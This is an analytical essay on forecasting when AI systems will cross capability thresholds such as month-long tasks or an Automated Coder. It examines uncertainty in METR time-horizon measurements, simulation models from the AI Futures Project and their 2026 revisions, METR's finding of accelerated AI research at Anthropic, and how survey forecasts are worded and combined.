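Measured horizons have very wide intervals, but these look less alarming when converted to calendar time. An interval from 8.5 to 55 hours covers 2.7 doublings, or about 10 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Cotra (2026), whose forecast for the end of 2026 already looked too low, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers 3.6 doublings, or 13 months.

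The distance to the threshold is similar in size to the uncertainty in the starting level. A work month is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, the longest horizon that METR's older tasks could measure reliably. These doublings take about 12 months at 3.6 months per doubling and about 22 months at the older pace of 196 days. Even a forecaster who knows the doubling time exactly could therefore be wrong by half the wait.

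The largest source of error is the choice of tasks, according to METR's March 2026 note. Only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to 30 hours, and a different selection could often halve or double a model's horizon. For instance, excluding the public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because the model did unusually well on a few public research-engineering tasks.

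A model's estimated horizon can also fall when its record improves. When the analyst changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it stays above 50% for longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

The human completion times for tasks are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the time horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

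*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how uncertainty in human completion times affects the doubling time. METR averages only the successful attempts and treats the result as exact. The reanalysis also accounts for failed attempts, tasks with few attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

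| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Shift in crossing date at 3.6 months per doubling | Shift at 196 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different choice of tasks | half or double | 3.6 months either way | 6.4 months either way |
| Different success curve | up to 35% lower | up to 2.2 months later | up to 4.0 months later |
| Noise in human times, central estimate | 30% lower | 1.9 months later | 3.3 months later |
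| Noise in human times, largest plausible effect | 60% lower | 4.8 months later | 8.5 months later |
| Failed human attempts included | 28–47% higher | 1.3–2.0 months earlier | 2.3–3.6 months earlier |
| Systematic error in human times | factor of 2.3 | 4.3 months either way | 7.7 months either way |

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor adds the same amount to every logarithm, which moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues noted that if the tasks of a given length happen to be easy for AI, the models' horizons will all be too high, so the slope is more certain than any single horizon.

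An error that depends on the length of the task changes the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger programmers had attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, the horizons of recent models are too low and the true doubling time is shorter than the measured one. Kwa and colleagues suspected a similar error in SWE-bench Verified, another set of software problems. The doubling time on those problems was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models released in 2024. They suggested that the SWE-bench annotators may have underestimated the lengths of the easier problems in particular.

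The estimate also depends on whose month of work defines the threshold. On a small set of METR's own programming issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's human times are closer to those of contractors. A month of a maintainer's work would therefore be 2.3 to 4.2 doublings beyond a month of a contractor's, or another 8 to 15 months even at the faster pace.

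### Whether every doubling is equally hard

Extrapolating a straight line gives the right date only if later doublings of the time horizon are about as hard as earlier ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this line with a curve that could bend but never fall, and estimated it together with the systems' abilities.

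The curve is nearly straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check that they had not fitted noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both models scored better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the predictions for the strongest systems were almost the same.

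A plot of the systems' estimated abilities, without conversion to hours, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly after a change of scale. The steady trend on METR's chart may therefore describe growth in ability better than growth in hours.

The difference matters most for long tasks. None of the 228 tasks takes more than about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty continues to rise in the same way beyond that. Going from 30 to 167 hours takes 2.5 doublings, or 9 months at 3.6 months each. If each of these doublings is half as hard as the earlier ones, the increase takes 4.5 months, and if each is twice as hard, it takes 18 months. Resolving this uncertainty requires longer tasks with reliable human times, not better statistics on shorter tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to time because somebody has to spend weeks on each one.

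### Published crossing dates

The most detailed set of dates comes from Malo, Yu and Qiu's *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of whether companies will write their own software instead of buying it. They fitted one line to leading models since 2023, with a doubling time of 129 days, and another to models since 2019. To get an interval, they drew a new list of models at random from the original list, with repeats allowed, and refitted the line. They did this 10,000 times and reported the middle 90% of the crossing dates.

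Models had already completed tasks longer than an 8-hour work day at 50% success. At that success rate, the trend since 2023 reaches tasks of a 40-hour work week in December 2026 and a work month in September 2027, with an interval of April 2027 to February 2028 for the work month. The trend since 2019 reaches the same lengths in November 2027 and November 2028. At 80% success, the trend since 2023 reaches a work month in September 2028 and a work year in January 2030, while the trend since 2019 reaches them in August 2030 and August 2032.

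Malo and colleagues left out models with horizons above 16 hours because METR had warned that measurements in that range are unreliable. Omitting the highest measurements tends to flatten the trend line. The highest was 17.4 hours, for a model released in April 2026. If the horizon kept doubling every 129 days from there, it would reach a work month in about June 2027 instead of September. If Astra did reach a work week in September 2026, it was also three months ahead of the faster line, though on a different set of tasks.

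Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, drew on many more tests. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which a model's score depends on the gap between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To convert units into task lengths, they compared the scale with METR's horizons and obtained

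horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58).

Extending the trend to October 2028 gave them a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The ends of this interval match the formula only if a week means all 168 hours, which is about one work month (167 hours). The forecast therefore puts the best models well beyond month-long tasks by October 2028. Starting from GPT-5's score of 2.65 in October 2025, the formula reaches 167 hours in about October 2027. The date becomes May 2027 if the growth rate is at the high end of its interval, or March 2028 if it is at the low end.

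These dates nearly match those from the faster line of Malo and colleagues, but they do not independently confirm them, because both calculations use METR's horizons to convert to hours. The conversion in the *Rosetta Stone* formula is also based on models with horizons of a few hours at most, so applying it to horizons of months assumes that the steps in difficulty stay even.

### What the intervals leave out

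Each published interval covers only some of the uncertainty. METR calculates its interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days for models since 2023, by resampling the tasks and keeping the models fixed. Malo and colleagues' interval of 102 to 154 days reflects the scatter of the models around the trend line but doesn't account for the choice of tasks. Each interval is about 20% either way. If the two errors are independent, the combined range is about 29% either way, or roughly six months in each direction over five doublings.

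Resampling models one at a time also treats each model's distance from the line as independent of the others. Successive models often come from the same few companies and share training methods, so a method that puts one model above the line is likely to put the next one above it too. If neighbouring deviations had a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halved with each further step along the series, a long series would contain only about a third as much information as one with independent deviations. The correct interval would then be about 1.7 times as wide, and the ten-month interval for the work month would become 17 months.

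A test by Malo and colleagues suggests that deviations from the trend are correlated across models. They fitted a line to leading models released before February 2025 and compared it with the eight that followed. All eight had horizons above the line, by a median factor of 3.6. If each model independently had an even chance of being above the line, all eight would be above it once in 256 times.

Two explanations fit this result, and they imply different crossing dates for distant thresholds. A new training method might have raised ability once, after which growth continued at the old rate. A factor of 3.6 is 1.8 doublings, so at about seven months each, every later crossing would come roughly a year sooner. If growth itself became faster, the gap keeps widening, and the crossing date for a work-year threshold moves earlier by more than the date for a work-month threshold. Distant crossings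 come even sooner under the accelerating-doublings formula, where each doubling takes less time than the last.

Resampling cannot show whether the slope will change in the future, because each resample fits a straight line to data from past models. METR itself extrapolates more cautiously than most. When it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, it limited its assessment of risks from further development to the next six months and made the assessment conditional on no break in the trend.

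There are signs that such a break has happened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, probably mostly because AI systems do part of the research (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). A wait of 12 months at the earlier rate would shrink to between 4 and 9 months. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

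The choice of starting year is the simplest omission and one of the largest. In Malo and colleagues' results, it moves the projected date for work-month tasks at 50% success by 14 months, which is more than the width of the interval around the date from the faster trend. At 80% success, the date moves by 23 months. Forecasters who are unsure which years are relevant can treat the slope as a common factor. Simulation models such as the AI Futures Model are meant to derive changes in slope from their causes.

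### If computing power grows more slowly

The slope could also flatten. In the compute-slowdown model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, halving the growth of compute doubles the horizon's doubling time. Slower compute growth therefore delays month-long tasks at 80% reliability by seven years in their model.

The delay is so long partly because GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was 8.6 doublings short of a work month, and a slowdown lengthens every later doubling. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the growth rate of compute halves after six months, a threshold 3.4 doublings away takes 18 months to reach instead of 12, but one 8.6 doublings away takes 56 months instead of 31. None of the intervals above allows for such a slowdown, although a slowdown in data centre construction would be visible well before it affected the horizon.

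The seven-year figure now looks too long. The model assumes that the horizon grows at a constant rate, but METR's later estimates show it growing faster in the second half of 2019 to 2025. If METR is right that AI already causes much of the acceleration at Anthropic, progress also depends less on compute than the model assumes. Slower growth in compute would still lengthen the wait to the extent that researchers, whether human or AI, need compute for their experiments.

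### Benchmark tasks and real work

These dates all apply to tasks that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on others of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that models will cross the threshold later on messy work, with a similar doubling time.

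Results from 2026 are weaker on tasks that require judgement. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither result gives a trend yet, so nobody can extrapolate a date for crossing a threshold from them.

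Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, a difference of 5.0 and 5.4 doublings. Even if the internal horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the benchmark's pace, they would reach any given length about a year and a half later than the benchmark horizons. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than that between June and October, which would make the delay longer.

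The comparison has weaknesses. Naam had no METR measurements for the newest models, so he estimated their horizons from a general capability index. Some of the internal tasks may also be impossible, for example because information is missing. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length are impossible, no system can reach 80% success at any length, and a 50% horizon would be the fairer comparison. Four months is also a very short record for estimating a slope. Even so, a forecaster whose threshold is a month of real research should treat spring or autumn 2027 as a date for the benchmark alone, and add a delay for real research that could easily exceed a year.

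## Estimates from simulation models of AI progress

Simulation models calculate how factors such as slower growth in computing power, or AI systems taking over part of the research, will change a trend's slope. The best-known one is the AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project use for their forecasts. Its first major threshold is the *Automated Coder*, an AI system so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

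### A version with three inputs

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a model simple enough to work out by hand. It tracks the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. A factor of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the model assumes that the factor minus 1 grows exponentially. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the factor minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

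| Inputs | Doublings needed | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up 1.2x instead of 2x | 6.57 | May 2029 |
| Present speed-up 4x instead of 2x | 2.66 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months instead of 5 | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder at 32x instead of 20x | 4.95 | September 2028 |

The alternative values come from the evidence the forecasters considered. A METR experiment found speed-ups of 1.04x to 1.2x, although METR thought these were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4x in April 2026, up from 1.25x seven months earlier, which implies a doubling time of about 2 months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was above the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to 5 months, partly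 in deference to colleagues who expected slower growth. The 32x figure is the full model's median.

The two estimates of the present speed-up give crossing dates 20 months apart, even though both describe programmers working in the same year. Better measurement of the present speed-up could therefore narrow this forecast considerably, but nobody can measure the 20x requirement until it is nearly met.

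### From random draws to a distribution of dates

A simulation uses a range of values for each input instead of a single estimate. Each run draws the inputs that stay fixed over time once and records the date when the threshold is crossed. The share of runs that have not crossed the threshold by a given date estimates the survival probability, which is the chance that the threshold is still uncrossed on that date.

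Suppose the doubling time in the simple model is 3, 5 or 10 months, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and the other inputs are certain. If each run keeps the same doubling time, the threshold is 13, 21 or 42 months away. The table compares this with a simulation that draws a new doubling time every year.

| | Drawn once per run | Redrawn every year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected time | 24 months | 21 months |
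| Chance of no crossing within 3 years | 25% | 1.6% |
| Expected time if the first year is slow | 42 months | 28 months |

A path stays below the threshold for three years only if all three years are slow. With one draw per run, the probability of this is one in four, because a single slow draw applies to every year. With a new draw each year, it takes three slow draws in a row, and the probability falls to one in 64. Yearly draws therefore eliminate nearly all of the late crossings, because faster years offset slow ones.

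The figures in the last row differ because, as in the two-world example, a slow first year is a sign of more slow years only when a single draw applies to every year. A single draw is appropriate for an input that is uncertain but fixed, such as the difficulty of the remaining problems. An input that changes over time, such as investment, needs to vary from year to year in the model.

Running the simulation more times reduces only numerical noise. With 10,000 runs, an estimated probability of 4% has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, which doesn't account for errors in the ranges the forecaster chose.

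### How automated research feeds back

The full model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), simulates the growth of *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. At each step, human researchers, AI systems and experiments produce better algorithms. These raise effective compute, which makes the next AI systems better at research, so they find further improvements sooner.

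The loop slows down because each improvement is harder to find than the one before, and because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A company with unlimited programmers would still have to wait for its experiments to finish.

The model therefore treats programming separately from *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. After the Automated Coder, the next major threshold is the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which also matches the company's best human researcher in taste and so makes the company's human researchers obsolete. Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term is for *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, which matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly all mental work. The model also has a threshold for superintelligence, at which the gap between AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best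 humans and the median professional.

Whether the feedback keeps accelerating depends on whether research taste improves fast enough to outweigh ideas getting harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs, if taste were the only thing improving after full automation, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 1.2 times as long as the last. But the doublings get shorter in 38% of the runs, and in 17% each takes less than 0.7 times as long as the one before. By the formula for accelerating doublings, ten doublings take 26 times as long as the first at a ratio of 1.2, but only 3.2 times as long at a ratio of 0.7. A forecast for superintelligence therefore combines runs that reach it months after full automation with runs that take decades.

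The model's inputs for progress in coding and in research taste are also correlated, so runs that automate coding early tend to go faster through the later stages. The ratio is below about 0.7 in 35% of the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, twice the share among all runs. If the distribution of each stage's length is held fixed, this correlation widens the range of dates for the later thresholds but does not change the expected total time, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Kokotajlo was unsure that the correlation was right. He argued that if full automation comes late, companies will have so much computing power by then that the later stages might go extremely fast.

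### The original model and its critic

The team published an earlier timelines model in April 2025 with its AI 2027 scenario. A few months later, a critic who writes as titotal argued that hardly any of the model had been tested against data. Titotal mainly objected to the assumption that METR's time horizon might grow faster than exponentially even without AI helping with research. The forecasters gave this a probability of 45%, but titotal found no evidence for it and no reason to prefer their particular curve. Titotal also pointed out that even the "exponential" case accelerated once the model added AI's help with research, and that a graph the team had publicised did not look like a typical run.

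Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted the points about the graph and the labelling, dropped one of the arguments for acceleration and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He disagreed that a model should leave out factors that lack data. He argued that automated research was bound to matter and that leaving it out would have made the forecast worse. He also said that without the built-in acceleration, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would still be above 10%. His revised model gave roughly 25 to 40%.

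They also disagreed about whether judgement should override a fitted curve. For one input to a version of the model, the date when AI would reach the top score on a set of research-engineering tasks, the forecasters used judgement instead of their fitted S-curve. Lifland defended this because a curve that levels off at 0.5 makes no sense when human reference solutions score 1.0. That is reasonable for one input, but a model with many such inputs mostly puts its makers' opinions into a consistent form. Its range of dates then reflects how uncertain its makers think they are, which may differ a lot from how often such forecasts are wrong.

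The team's own revision in December 2025 supports that worry. With every input at its median, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new one predicted December 2031. The forecasters attribute the five-year difference to these changes:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Weaker effect of AI on research before full coding automation | about 2 years later |
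| New estimates of the inputs, mostly for the time horizon | about 1 year later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year later |
| Experiments as a separate requirement | about 1 year later |

The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely, even though ideas get harder to find. It also overestimated how much systems halfway to a superhuman coder would speed up research, partly because of a programming error. More runs would not have revealed these problems, because every run used the same equations. AI Futures Project reports that the forecasters revised their views more because of the changes to the modelling than because of new evidence about AI.

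In April 2025, Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than his model's, because he expected the model to contain mistakes. In December he again used his judgement to move the new model's median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032.

### Revisions during 2026

Over the next eight months, the medians for an Automated Coder moved steadily earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
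|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress on METR's tasks. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace, so lowering the threshold accounts for about a third of his revision.

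Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August, the forecasters therefore added two other ways to place the threshold. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, as in the simple version, and the other the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Each forecaster then took a weighted mixture of the three distributions.

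Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him similar dates, and he became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the inputs for all three himself and the methods share the rest of the model. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

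Forecasters also adjust the output by hand. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead's runs gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. He then reweighted the runs to carry the change through to later thresholds. If the original figures were exactly 70% and 90%, each run that crossed before 2030 would count as 0.86 of a run, those that crossed from 2030 to 2034 would keep their weight, and later ones would count double. Reweighting changes how much each run counts but not its path, so each run's forecast for the years after the Automated Coder stays the same.

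All the August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. They leave out delays from a treaty, a new law or a voluntary pause, so a forecaster who wants the actual expected time has to account for these separately.

### One distribution, three very different dates

The August forecasts for an Automated Coder include the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, which are enough for a rough estimate of the expected time, given an assumption about the dates between them. The estimates in the table are based on a constant conditional chance within each interval, with the last interval's chance continuing indefinitely. Times are counted from mid-August 2026.

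| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Median time | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 2.4 years | 8.3 years |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 3.4 years | 15 years |

Lifland's probability that the threshold has not yet been crossed falls from 90% to 50% between June 2027 and January 2030, which implies about a 20% chance of crossing each year, given no earlier crossing. The probability then takes almost 41 years to fall from 50% to 10%, which implies a chance of about 4% a year. The time before January 2030 contributes 2.5 years to his expected time, the period from then until October 2070 contributes 10.1 years, and the time after that contributes 2.5 years. More than four-fifths of the expected time therefore comes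 from scenarios in which the threshold is still uncrossed at the median date of January 2030.

Kokotajlo's chance of the threshold being crossed in a given year, if it hasn't been crossed already, barely changes. It is about 51% per year before his median and 49% per year after it, so his expected time is only six months longer than his median. The two forecasters' medians are about two years apart, but their expected times differ by more than 13 years because they disagree far more about what happens if AI progress disappoints than about the next two years.

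Halstead also gave probabilities for January 2030 and January 2035, which allow a partial check of the interpolation. Including them changes his expected time only from 8.3 to 8.0 years. The assumption about the far future matters more. A sudden drop in Lifland's chance from 20% to 4% a year in January 2030 is implausible. If the chance instead declines smoothly after that date, in inverse proportion to the time since August 2026, it is roughly 17% a year in early 2030 and 1.4% in 2070. This curve passes through the same percentiles, but its expected time is infinite, even though its restricted mean with a cut-off at October 2070 is only 9.9 years, compared with 12.7 under constant chances.

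Kokotajlo's short expected time is also sensitive to a small chance of a very late crossing. In December 2025, he gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. AGI is a harder threshold than an Automated Coder, but if the same 6% applied to an Automated Coder, his expected time could rise from 1.7 to about 5.5 years without changing his three published percentiles.

A reporter could accurately summarize Lifland's forecast for an Automated Coder by its most likely date, its median or its expected date, which are years apart. Under the constant-chance assumption, his most probable twelve-month period begins in June 2027, with a probability of 18%. His median is January 2030, and his expected date is in late 2041.

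This problem affected newspaper coverage of the December 2025 update. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted a new forecast of the early 2030s for autonomous coding with the earlier scenario's 2027. In a later note to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that 2027 was their most likely year when they published, and that their medians were later. For a superhuman coder, Kokotajlo's median had been 2028 and Lifland's 2030. By December, their medians for the slightly easier Automated Coder were late 2029 and mid-2032, so each had moved by roughly two years. Comparing the scenario's year with Lifland's new median makes the change look more than twice as large.

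It is especially easy to mistake a date in a scenario for the median or expected date. A scenario has to give every event a date, and its writers naturally choose a likely one. An event can be late by much more than it can be early, so the median falls after the most likely year and the expected date falls later still.

### A surprise in November 2026

Each simulation run keeps the same inputs throughout, so forecasters can update on events by giving more weight to the runs that predicted them. The years remaining until the threshold in those runs become the new forecast. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic found that model capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, which greatly surprised the forecasters and gave them reason to update.

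METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

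METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work and interviewed about fifteen employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping competitors. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it would not necessarily settle the matter.

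Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpreted METR's estimates to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had assigned a probability below 4% to a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November. The correction that had delayed the December 2025 forecast most had weakened AI's modelled effect on research before full coding automation, and that effect now looked too small.

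The forecasters then kept only the runs that matched the new estimate. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Kokotajlo had previously forecast a 50% chance of reaching that threshold before 2029. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates became later, because a typical run that reaches 1.7x in November rises more steeply than one that goes from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November.

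They compared the result with simpler extrapolations, most of which leave out any further acceleration from automated research:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulation runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
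| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. The simpler methods give similar dates without relying on the rare runs that passed the filter. But these methods are not independent of METR's finding, since several use data from the same company over the same period.

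### How far to trust the filtered runs

Keeping only the runs that match the measurement treats it as exact. In the earlier example with doubling times of 3, 5 and 10 months, the speed-up after six months would be 5x, 3.3x and 2.5x. If a survey then finds 5x, a strict filter keeps only the fast runs, and the expected crossing moves to September 2027. But suppose the survey is noisy, and a true speed-up of 5x is three times as likely to produce a 5x result as a true speed-up of 3.3x, and twelve times as likely as one of 2.5x. The fast runs then have a probability of only 57%, and the expected crossing is in January 2028. Weighting each run by how well it predicts the measurement is safer than discarding every run that doesn't match.

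If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3x to 3x implies that AI contributed between 1.2x and 2.4x. The 1.4x estimate that includes other companies' models implies a contribution of about 1.3x. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, so a contribution of 1.3x would hardly be a surprise. Only the unreleased models clearly indicate acceleration, because the results for public models alone are also consistent with a single jump in capability and no lasting change in pace.

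When an outcome with a forecast probability below 4% occurs, it is also evidence against the forecasting model. Suppose a forecaster had given a 10% chance that the model's equations were badly wrong, and a 30% chance of a speed-up this large if they were. After the speed-up, the chance that the equations are badly wrong rises to about 45%, and the simulation runs that match the speed-up give no information about what happens in that case. The forecasters looked for mistakes in the model's equations and inputs, but they describe that analysis as highly preliminary.

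Whether AI could have caused so much of the acceleration depends on how much faster it makes researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that the doubling would require algorithms to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast, because they are only one source of progress. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, researchers would have to be sped up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as progress accelerates, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times in informal polls.

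Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, does not find such figures credible. By his calculation, even a 7x speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their computing power, to keep the latest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3x, which would make overall progress only 10 to 12% faster. The survey probably understates AI's total effect, because it counts only the gain since GPT-5.2, which was already useful. It also covers OpenAI rather than Anthropic. But the researchers said what they would give up, which is harder to exaggerate than a speed-up multiple in an informal poll.

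Tadepalli's other main objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If the effects multiply and progress has become twice as fast, everything else contributes a factor of 1.6, close to the 1.7 that the forecasters used. But that factor falls to 1.13, almost what the OpenAI survey implies, if the true acceleration is 1.4 times.

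Neither objection therefore undoes the November revision unless the measured acceleration is also near the low end of METR's range. The forecasters' best replies are that METR saw more evidence than it could publish and still put the acceleration at about 2, and that straight-line extrapolations of the recent pace reach a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 without any further speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A forecaster who can't see the redacted evidence should move the dates earlier but keep substantial weight on runs with a speed-up of 1.2x or 1.3x, which cross the threshold after February 2027.

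The case for moving the date of Top-Expert-Dominating AI is weaker. Tadepalli points out that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research, whereas many people who expect a long wait think progress in other fields will depend on data that AI companies cannot collect quickly. The simulation estimates general ability from research ability, using a conversion that its makers call very rough. Every run uses this conversion, so filtering the runs by the speed of AI research cannot test it.

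## Estimates from expert forecasts, and how to combine them

Survey organisers ask many people when they expect the threshold to be crossed, whereas a simulation model relies on its makers' opinions about many separate inputs. A survey needs no model, but the organisers still have to choose how to word the question and how to combine the answers, and either choice can move the result by decades.

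### Two ways of asking

A forecaster can give the probability that the threshold is crossed by a given year, or the year by which that probability reaches a given level. Both answers are points on the same curve, so they should be consistent.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers that AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and the other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

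In the raw answers, reported by Adamczewski (2024) in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the median probabilities were 10, 30 and 50%, and the median waits were 5, 20 and 50 years. Researchers from the same population therefore gave a crossing within 20 years either a 30% or a 50% chance, depending on the question they were asked. After Grace and colleagues combined the answers within each half, the 50% date was 34 years away for the group asked for probabilities and 17 years away for the group asked for waits.

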